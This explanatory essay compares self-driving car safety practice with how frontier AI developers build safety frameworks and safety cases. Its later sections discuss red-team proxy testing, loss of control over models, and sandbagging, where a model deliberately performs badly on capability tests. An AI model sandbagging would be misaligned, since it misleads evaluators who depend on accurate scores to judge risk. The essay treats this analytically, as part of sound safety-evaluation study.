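# What language model developers took from self-driving car safety practice

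## Why compare self-driving cars with language models?

Self-driving cars and large language models are both products of machine learning. Engineers train neural networks on large amounts of data instead of writing out every rule the system follows, and companies have put both into public use. By the time ChatGPT made language models widely known in late 2022, self-driving car companies and their regulators had already spent years studying how to tell whether such a system is safe enough, and that work had produced four practices.

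A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In a disengagement report, a company tells a regulator about the times during road tests when driving switched from the automated system to a human. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that engineers designed a system to handle. The US government introduced mandatory crash reporting in 2021 through the Standing General Order, which requires companies to notify the federal road safety regulator of crashes involving automated driving. Companies that train language models have since built their own safety practices, some of which look much like these four.

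### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Most of the automation in cars on sale today is driver assistance. Lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control holds its distance from the car in front. A car that combines them can steer and change speed for long stretches, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human watching the road.

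Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. Driver assistance ends at Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives in certain places or traffic conditions, but someone in the driver's seat has to take over on request. At Level 4, no one in the car has to take over inside the service area. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none is commercially available. Robotaxis are Level 4, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the cities with Level 4 services.

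Going from Level 2 to Level 4 removes the person who used to catch the mistakes. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen go through the industry's standards term by term and explain how heavily older safety engineering relied on that person. Under ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers decide how much protection a danger calls for partly by rating its controllability, roughly how well the people involved could still avert the harm. With nobody at the wheel, it is unclear what that rating should be. Operating limits raise a similar difficulty. A pilot is responsible for avoiding extreme weather, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has reached its limits and respond safely.

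### Who oversees the cars

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. According to NHTSA's website, companies test their own vehicles and certify that they comply. NHTSA does not license new models before they go on sale. It has stronger powers once a model is on sale. It can investigate, and if it finds a breach of the standards or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can require a recall. The manufacturer must then repair the fault at its own expense, which for an automated driving system (ADS) sometimes means updating the cars' software over the air.

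NHTSA is working on the first federal standard to test how well an ADS drives. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, explained the plan in an interview published in Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to first ask for comment on which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to measure them, and it aims to finish before President Trump's current term ends. The effort follows some conspicuous failures. Alphabet's Waymo, the US leader in paid robotaxi rides, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

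The states remain responsible for licensing, registration and enforcing traffic law. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that a national strategy released by the Department of Transportation in September 2026 does not change this division of authority. California uses its authority more fully than most states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, which companies must obtain in that order. Under rules the DMV announced in April 2026, companies must submit a safety case and, for ordinary passenger cars, complete 50,000 miles of testing at each of the two test stages (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

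The DMV can also revoke a permit or restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it operates in. A robotaxi company in San Francisco therefore needs the state's permission before it starts, and deals with the federal regulator mostly after something has gone wrong. It must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi operators. The new rules don't change those requirements, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

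### Frontier developers and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. As an agent, it can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Much of what these companies tell the public about severe risks is in two kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

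Most frameworks set capability thresholds, each describing an ability that would make severe harm markedly more likely if a model had it. OpenAI's framework has two tiers, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. At the Critical threshold, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

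Frameworks also cover how the company protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft, how often it runs its tests, and who checks that it follows the policy. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but it counted these before Anthropic changed its pause commitments in February 2026. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Developers still choose their own thresholds, whereas carmakers certify their vehicles against standards that NHTSA wrote.

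A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, giving its test results and safeguards. If the framework contains a threshold for biological weapons, a reader would look in the system card for evidence on whether the model has crossed it. The tests Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, are typical of that evidence. According to METR, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

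### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, which the car then hit. The hazard was the faulty tracking, and the harm was the collision. For a language model, a common example of a hazard is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. One of Anthropic's thresholds uses similar wording. A model can have this ability without anyone having been harmed, just as the robotaxi had a tracking fault before it hit the bus.

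Risk depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. If a self-driving car's software loses track of half a bus, a crash is quite likely, but at city speeds it will seldom kill anyone. A biological attack could kill a great many people, but it is much less likely to follow from a model's ability to help with one, since somebody still has to want the weapon, get the materials and succeed in the laboratory. Neither field requires zero risk. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, and both NHTSA and the California DMV use the same phrase, though California's rules don't define it.

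Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts events. Ten crashes in a hundred thousand miles is a rate a thousand times higher than ten crashes in a hundred million miles. Waymo knew how many miles its cars had driven, so it could calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. Its 2023 review of roughly 7 million driverless miles reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human driving. The comparison was still imperfect because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, such cars drive only in limited areas, and frequent software updates mean the car on the road may perform differently from the one in the statistics.

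A language model's exposure might be the number of conversations it has, or the number of tasks it completes if it works as an agent. Fifty reports of a model helping with a cyberattack could reflect a serious weakness or a very rare failure, depending on how many times people asked for such help.

### Failures that are hard to list in advance

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, made the case for comparing self-driving cars with language models in IEEE Spectrum in July 2023. Her article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, says the AI in vehicles rests on the same principles as ChatGPT and other models like it. Shared principles alone are a weak reason for the comparison, since a spam filter can be a learned system too. Cummings's slide set *Deploying AI* gives a more useful one by drawing five lessons from self-driving cars for "any kind of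 algorithmic decision maker", including that failure modes can be surprising.

San Francisco's robotaxis surprised people in this way. A car that could not handle a situation might stop where it was, which is a reasonable way to avoid a crash, but some stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. According to Koopman and Widen, the city's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively led to an injury, and many involved no collision, so an engineer who had listed every way a car might hit something could have missed the problem. Other robotaxis dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines along the street, and one drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

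ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers cars whose parts all work as designed but whose design falls short. Safety engineers who follow it keep testing and analysing until they have made the category of "unknown hazardous" scenarios acceptably small. Koopman and Widen object that this method assumes engineers can write complete enough specifications before the car goes into service.

Frontier developers have a similar difficulty, and their lists of dangers differ widely. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, the automation of machine learning research, and misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Part of the difference may come from how much each company is willing to commit to, but the lists would probably vary less if the hazards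 were easy to enumerate. Still, a practice built around driving may not fit a general-purpose model, because a car has a single job and people use these models for almost anything.

### Borrowing, shared ancestry and resemblance

Two fields can end up with the same practice without either copying the other, so tracing where a practice came from requires documents. A practice counts as documented borrowing if the people who brought it into frontier AI cite self-driving cars. It counts as shared ancestry if both fields took it from an older industry, such as nuclear power or aviation. If the two versions look alike but no document connects them, it counts only as a resemblance. This test will miss some real influence, because people can carry an idea from one job to the next without recording where they got it.

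Developers have adopted a practice if they use it in much the same form as the car companies do, and adapted it if they keep its purpose but change what it measures, who has to see it or what happens as a result. If nothing they do serves that purpose, they have not taken it up. These categories depend on how developers use the practice, not on whether it has a documented link to cars.

The safety case shows how hard it can be to tell whether language model developers took an idea from self-driving cars or both fields took it from older industries. UL 4600, a safety standard specific to autonomous vehicles, takes its definition of "safety case" from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. Buhl and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* helped to define the term for language models, justify the idea by its use in "nuclear power, aviation, and autonomous vehicles".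 The passage appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers have used safety cases. Self-driving cars come last in the list, and the works that Buhl and colleagues cite in support date from 2007, 2012 and 2016, before UL 4600 existed.

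## How did safety cases become a condition for driverless cars?

Histories of the safety case usually start with British nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant, and the licence requires it to justify the plant's safety in writing to government inspectors. The inspectors review the company's reasoning and decide whether to accept it, rather than supplying a complete set of design rules.

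Other British industries adopted the idea, in some cases after a disaster. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators identify the major hazards on each installation and show how they control them, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The Ministry of Defence required much the same of its suppliers through standards such as Def Stan 00-56, the source of UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules it adopted in 2026, repeats the British standard's three adjectives in the same order, defining a safety case as a structured argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case".

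The Ministry of Defence also had one of the best-known safety case failures. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years.

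### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in central Phoenix". Engineers break the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, which might be a track test, a simulation or an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails. A safety case also needs an argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. The argument is easy to leave out, but even ten thousand test results don't make a safety case unless someone explains why those tests would show that the car is safe.

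Each claim also needs a stated context, because a car that is safe in Phoenix may not be safe in a Boston snowstorm. For a self-driving car, most of the context is the operational design domain (ODD).

Many engineers draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, a circle holds a piece of evidence, and a box with rounded ends holds context. Arrows lead down from each claim to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that still has no support. The diagram makes such gaps easy to spot, but readers still have to examine the evidence to judge its quality.

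### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings the following year.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away and had plenty of room to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact,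 it held back its response for another second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.

The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver's inattention, but it also faulted Uber's procedures for assessing risk and its supervision of test drivers. Uber had no formal safety plan at the time. A safety case might not have saved Herzberg, since the Nimrod had one and still crashed. But writing one would have given Uber's engineers a reason to write down what the car would do if someone crossed mid-block, and to notice that they had no good way of handling it.

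Uber shut down its self-driving programme for nine months. On 16 July 2019 it released what Quartz called the industry's first safety case, and it invited other companies to join in. Uber called it a safety case framework, which was more accurate because the company did not publish the evidence. The framework was a tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim was that Uber's self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below that were claims that the vehicles were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, each with further claims beneath it.

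In a mailing-list thread titled *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Martyn Thomas (2019) complained that Uber had published its goals without addressing the hard questions, such as how safe is safe enough and what evidence would prove it. He wanted Uber to work through one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, in full. He also asked why the company hadn't started from the processes that Airbus, Siemens and Boeing already used.

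A week later, BJ Martin (2019) defended Uber in the same thread, pointing out that no regulator had made the company do this and that its competitors had sent the federal government little more than marketing material about their safety values. Both had a point. A tree of unsupported claims can't show that a car is safe, but it lets outsiders ask about a particular claim, which is hard to do with marketing material.

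### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020, with Philip Koopman as its principal author. Engineers using the standard work through long lists of topics and either cover each one in the safety case or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the development team then assesses the result. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a driving test. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that safety cases have become a best practice for self-driving cars since UL 4600 appeared. Both worked for Edge Case Research, a company that Wagner and Koopman had founded, so they had an interest in the standard's success, but Waymo and Aurora also published their own approaches to safety cases in those years.

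UL 4600 also gave a prominent role to the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement taken in operation that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Companies already track numbers such as average braking distance or how often passengers complain about a jerky ride, but engineers tie an SPI to a specific claim and set a limit in advance. If the measurement goes past the limit, the claim is false, and the company has to fix the car or change the argument. SPIs matter because a company writes much of its safety case before its cars have met everything they will meet on the road, so some of its assumptions will be wrong.

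### An example: a pedestrian at night

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis after dark on city streets with a 35 mph limit. One small branch of its safety case might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part | Shape in GSN | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The car poses no unreasonable risk to people who cross in front of it at night |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Streets with working lamps, a 35 mph limit and a dry surface |
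| Strategy | Parallelogram | Take detection, prediction and braking in turn |
| Smaller claim | Rectangle | The car settles on a correct prediction of the person's path while it is still at least 40 metres away |
| Evidence | Circle | Track tests with dummies in dark clothing; recordings of real night-time crossings, replayed through the current software |

The 40 metres is based on the car's stopping distance. At 35 mph, a car that takes half a second to react covers about 8 metres before it starts to brake. Hard braking takes another 17 or 18, for a total of roughly 25 metres. The remaining 15 metres are a margin for things like worn tyres. The claim about braking would need its own evidence.

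For an SPI, the company could count late predictions, meaning crossings where the car had a clear view but settled on the person's path only after coming within 40 metres. Suppose testing produced two late predictions per 10,000 crossings, and the argument holds for rates up to five. If the fleet then records twelve, the claim has failed. The cars may not have hit anyone, since people often see a car coming and wait, but the company would still have to find the cause. It might be a software update or pedestrians wearing winter coats, and the company should probably stop driving at night until it finds out.

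Engineers have to choose the indicator carefully. One that measured only how early the car detected a pedestrian would have given an excellent result in Tempe, where the sensors picked up Herzberg from 110 metres. The car failed at prediction, and only an indicator tied to prediction would have revealed that. The car also won't log a crossing if it never detects the pedestrian. To count those crossings, the company has to go back over its recordings with slower, more accurate software or with human reviewers.

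### How Aurora and Waymo went about it

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, bought Uber's self-driving unit in a deal announced in December 2020. When Aurora published its own framework in 2021, it kept Uber's five headings. In slides, Lieu (2021) explained that Aurora used a safety case because no single test, standard or best practice covers every aspect of a self-driving vehicle's safety, and because the relationships between its components are hard to convey without a structured argument. Aurora combined GSN with ordinary prose, and its claims covered the whole company as well as the vehicle.

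The framework also had to work at different stages of development. Nat Beuse, who led safety at Aurora, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the company could adapt its claims to vehicles with or without a human operator, on test tracks or public roads. Aurora later used the safety case to decide when to launch. It announced in 2025 that it had completed the case for its route between Dallas and Houston, and then began running driverless trucks there.

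Waymo took a more abstract approach. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), writing for the company, give the top-level goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk", as in ISO 26262. Waymo's engineers break that goal down by layer, considering separately the hardware, the car's driving behaviour and the way the company runs its fleet. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) presents this approach as a way to judge whether any safety case is sufficient, whatever method was used to build it.

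Waymo has addressed Thomas's question about how much evidence is enough, at least in principle, and has published a good deal of crash data. But neither company has published its complete safety case, so an outsider can't follow either one's argument from the top claim down to the evidence.

### Why test miles cannot settle the question

A simpler method would be to drive the cars until the record speaks for itself. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, worked out how far that would be in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the human rate *r* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If a self-driving car has exactly that rate, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the deathless record has to be so long that a car at the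 human rate would manage it by luck only 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need twelve and a half years to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, provided nobody died. If one person died, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles to show this. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

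Companies with California permits drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At that pace, they would together need about thirty years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo's commercial service has accumulated miles much faster, driving 61.5 million in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. But a regulator wants to know whether the cars are safe before the public rides in them or shares the streets with them, as it did during those miles.

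The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, told the DMV that developers update their software continually during testing, sometimes several times a day. Most of a company's test miles were therefore driven by software it no longer uses. The company needs to justify how far it counts those miles towards a new version.

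Test miles provide more evidence about common events than rare ones. RAND used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the same formula requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Waymo could therefore draw useful conclusions about injuries after 7 million driverless miles in 2023, but could conclude very little about deaths.

### What California now requires

The federal government has asked for much less than a safety case. Since 2017, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. The NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash that NHTSA make these assessments compulsory, but they are still voluntary. Inside Global Tech explains that NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them, that they don't count towards any permit, and that companies have tended to write high-level descriptions of their products. Martin dismissed these assessments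 as marketing.

California had permits, but under its 2018 rules a company did not have to work its way up through them. The rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 turned the permits into a sequence with a minimum distance at each stage:

| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver | Miles before a major change to the permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
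| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A light vehicle thus needs 100,000 miles before it can carry paying passengers without a driver, and a heavy truck needs a million miles before it can carry commercial freight without one. Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage in other states if the conditions are comparable and the companies submit the same data that California requires. A Level 3 car, which needs someone in the driver's seat, can skip the driverless stage. The last column applies when a company wants to make a substantial change, such as to where or on which days its vehicles operate.

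These distances are tiny next to RAND's figure. A car as deadly as a human driver would have a 99.95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and a car a hundred times as deadly would have about a 95% chance. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV based the minimum for light vehicles on data from companies that had already obtained driverless testing permits, and the minimum for trucks on the distances fleets had driven in other states. It did not derive either from a death rate. The DMV wants enough driving to compare a company's record with the claims in its safety case, and it says it won't rely on mileage alone.

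The safety case has to cover 14 areas. Ten apply to every permit, including the intended use of the vehicles, the design of the system, testing, maintenance, cybersecurity and what the company does after a crash. The other four apply only when there is no driver: the ODD (the conditions the system is designed to drive in), remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers. A company that thinks an area doesn't apply must say why. The DMV took the areas from best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

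Across these areas, the company has to describe its evidence for five kinds of safety. Two concern faults in the system, the subject of ISO 26262, and shortcomings in its design, the subject of ISO 21448. Two more are cybersecurity and operational safety. The fifth is "artificial intelligence safety", by which the DMV means risks unique to machine learning. The DMV put the phrase in lower case in the final rules because it isn't based on a particular standard.

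The 14 areas do not include SPIs. The closest requirement is to describe the company's safety management system, including how it feeds lessons from operation back into the rest of the business. Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and (during testing) hard braking, in place of the old disengagement reports. This data could be used to show that a claim is false, but the rules leave it to the company or the DMV to compare the data with the claims.

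### What the industry objected to

The DMV received 80 written comments on its first formal proposal, many of them from companies that would need the permits. Aurora argued that mileage is not a reliable sign that a vehicle can operate safely within its ODD, and that the DMV should rely on the safety case instead. Waabi, another self-driving truck company, asked the DMV to count validated virtual testing towards the mileage minimums. The DMV agreed that the safety case was critical but kept the mileage requirement alongside it. It did exempt minor administrative changes from new mileage requirements, and the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a company that wants to amend a commercial permit use simulation to support its updated safety case, though the simulated miles still don't count towards the minimum.

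Waymo wanted experienced companies to report how their crash rates compare with human drivers' instead of reporting disengagements and hard braking. The DMV called the idea compelling but rejected it because small companies can't drive enough to produce statistically meaningful results, the same problem RAND had identified. Under Waymo's proposal, the DMV would have had a good measure for Waymo but no comparable one for newcomers.

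Companies objected to the safety case requirement for opposite reasons. Some commenters said it was too broad and went beyond the definition in UL 4600. Waymo said it asked for too little to be called a safety case. In Waymo's view, a true safety case consists of detailed claims and proprietary evidence, while the DMV was asking for descriptions and summaries, which Waymo suggested calling "core safety information documentation". The DMV rejected both complaints, though they are compatible. The requirement covers more subjects than some companies would include in a safety case, with less proof required on each. Companies submit a "comprehensive description" of the case because, the DMV explains, the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. Its reviewers can therefore check whether the argument is coherent, but they would have to request more material to check the evidence, which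 the rules allow.

Commenters also objected to the DMV's proposal that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. They said it was unclear what counted as material, and that submitting every change would be a burden. The DMV dropped the requirement, and a company now submits its description when it applies for, renews or substantially changes a permit, or when the DMV asks for it. The DMV describes a safety case as something manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life, so the version in the DMV's files may be well behind the one the company is using.

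The DMV can bring in outside experts to review a safety case, which raised worries about trade secrets. The DMV replied that contracts would bind the experts to confidentiality. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, was concerned that nobody had defined how the DMV would select these reviewers or what would qualify them. The final rules state only that the review "may involve consultation with third-party experts".

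## Do frontier developers write safety cases?

A robotaxi company in California must describe its safety case to the DMV before it can carry passengers without a driver, but no American regulator asks a frontier developer for one before it releases a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised arguments of this kind for their most dangerous models, and OpenAI writes internal reports that serve part of the same purpose. None of the three has published a complete safety case for a model it has released, although Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close.

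### How the idea arrived

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earliest detailed proposals for how developers could show that their models were safe. Researchers had been calling on developers to do this, and a bill in California would have required a "positive safety determination", but nobody had specified what the evidence should be. The paper proposed a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer would estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a set period and compare it with a limit, for example 0.1%.

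They took their methods from older industries. They justified using safety cases by pointing to their use in six British industries, citing a review written for healthcare. They modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The work they cited for this method was about aircraft. They also used a table of risk levels from civil aviation and discussed the Nimrod review. Their reference list contains nothing on self-driving cars.

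AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its staff wanted to sketch arguments for models more advanced than any that existed, especially arguments about losing control of them. They copied their definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56, as UL 4600 had done. The one trace of self-driving cars in the announcement is the term "Observational Design Domains", probably a mistake for "operational design domains", which it lists among the structured methods available for AI safety.

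Buhl, Sett and colleagues knew more about the work on cars. Their 2024 paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, listed autonomous vehicles among the industries that use safety cases and cited Waymo's 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues as an example. But they too took their definition from the Ministry of Defence. They treated self-driving cars as evidence that the method had spread to AI, and did not take the method itself from Waymo.

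The clearest borrowing is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which offers a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper says that templates developed "primarily for autonomous transport vehicles" influenced the structure of its argument. Those templates come from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who worked for the safety consultancy Adelard.

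Adelard's client was Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, which had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. Still, Bloomfield and colleagues cited UL 4600 and summarised why self-driving test cars had disengaged in 2016. Goemans and colleagues also took from them the idea of a "defeater", a stated reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

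The self-driving and language model fields both got the safety case from British safety engineering. The structure of the cyber template is a documented borrowing from autonomous vehicles, though it came through a defence project, not a robotaxi company. The two literatures now overlap more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites Koopman on UL 4600 and Wagner and Carlan's framework alongside the work on frontier models.

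### Inability and safeguards

Clymer and colleagues explain their main types of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, who couldn't steal it under any circumstances. Similarly, in what they call an inability argument, a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even with no restrictions. Or the robber might be in jail, which corresponds to arguing that the model could do harm but safeguards prevent it, for example by blocking dangerous requests and monitoring its output.

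To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer first asks a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to list the ways someone could use the model to cause one. Some of these would be reckless to test directly, so the red team designs safer proxy tasks. A model that fails the proxy tasks should also fail at the dangerous ones. For biological weapons, one proxy task might be answering questions about how people develop them.

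The developer then has to show that the model can't do the tasks. A model may fail because testers asked in the wrong way, so the testers also train it on examples of people completing the tasks and test it again. This isn't enough on its own, because users may later connect the model to tools that make it more capable. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail easier versions of the dangerous task too, as a margin of safety.

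To test a safeguards argument, the red team tries to get harmful help from the model with its protections switched on, and the developer has to explain why real attackers won't do better than the red team. The developer also has to keep the model's weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

Inability is the simpler argument, but it stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. Developers began to abandon the inability argument for biological risks in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent a few weeks later.

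Self-driving car companies could never make an inability argument, because any car that can carry passengers at 35 mph can kill a pedestrian. They have always had to argue that it won't. That is closer to what Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness, the argument that a system could cause harm but won't. It requires evidence about how the system behaves across the situations it will meet, including rare ones that testers never saw. Their last type of argument, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of a trustworthy AI adviser, has no real equivalent in cars either.

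### The cyber template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation much like GSN but with fewer symbols. Each argument can have a side-claim, which states what must be true for the argument to work.

The safety case's overall claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet measure such risks reliably. A month earlier, Buhl and colleagues had given an illustrative threshold of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. By the formula RAND applied to cars, confirming that from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

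The developer divides the risk into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the model. A side-claim is that the list covers every major area and that the combined risk is acceptable. The template develops only the cyberattack part, which it splits into conventional and novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test, at minimum, the scenarios that need the least skill. The reasoning is that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others, but an expert might benefit from advice that a beginner couldn't use.

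The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. These stand in for real attacks, as dummies in dark clothing stand in for pedestrians on a test track. The developer sets a threshold for each set of exercises. With the model's help, a non-expert must not perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

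A low score on the proxy exercises means little if they are unlike real attacks or the threshold is in the wrong place. The developer therefore needs experiments showing how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search, or at least expert estimates. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater (a reason the argument may fail) that the people choosing the exercises may prefer ones the model does badly on, because their company wants to release it. Having outsiders check the choice would help.

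The model may work through the exercises alone, with occasional hints from a tester, or as an assistant to human volunteers. Experiments with volunteers show most directly how much a beginner gains, but they are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Automated tests cover attackers who build an agent that can do more than they can.

Finally, the developer reports the scores and argues that they reflect the model's real abilities. The scores could be too low because testers didn't try hard enough, so testers should keep improving their prompts and tools until further work gains them little. The scores could also be too low because the model deliberately performed badly, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that these are the only important ways to underestimate a model. They thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of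 2024, but a developer could not simply assume that today.

The template deals with novel attacks separately, because nobody can design a test for an attack they haven't imagined. The developer instead provides evidence that it will monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. This resembles using safety performance indicators (SPIs) for cars, except that the template has no preset limit for novel attacks, so the developer would have to judge when things had gone wrong.

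### What the companies promise and publish

A test result or a system card is not a safety case by itself. Buhl and colleagues set a stricter requirement that is useful for judging the companies' documents. A developer must show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. The safety case must apply to a particular system in a stated setting.

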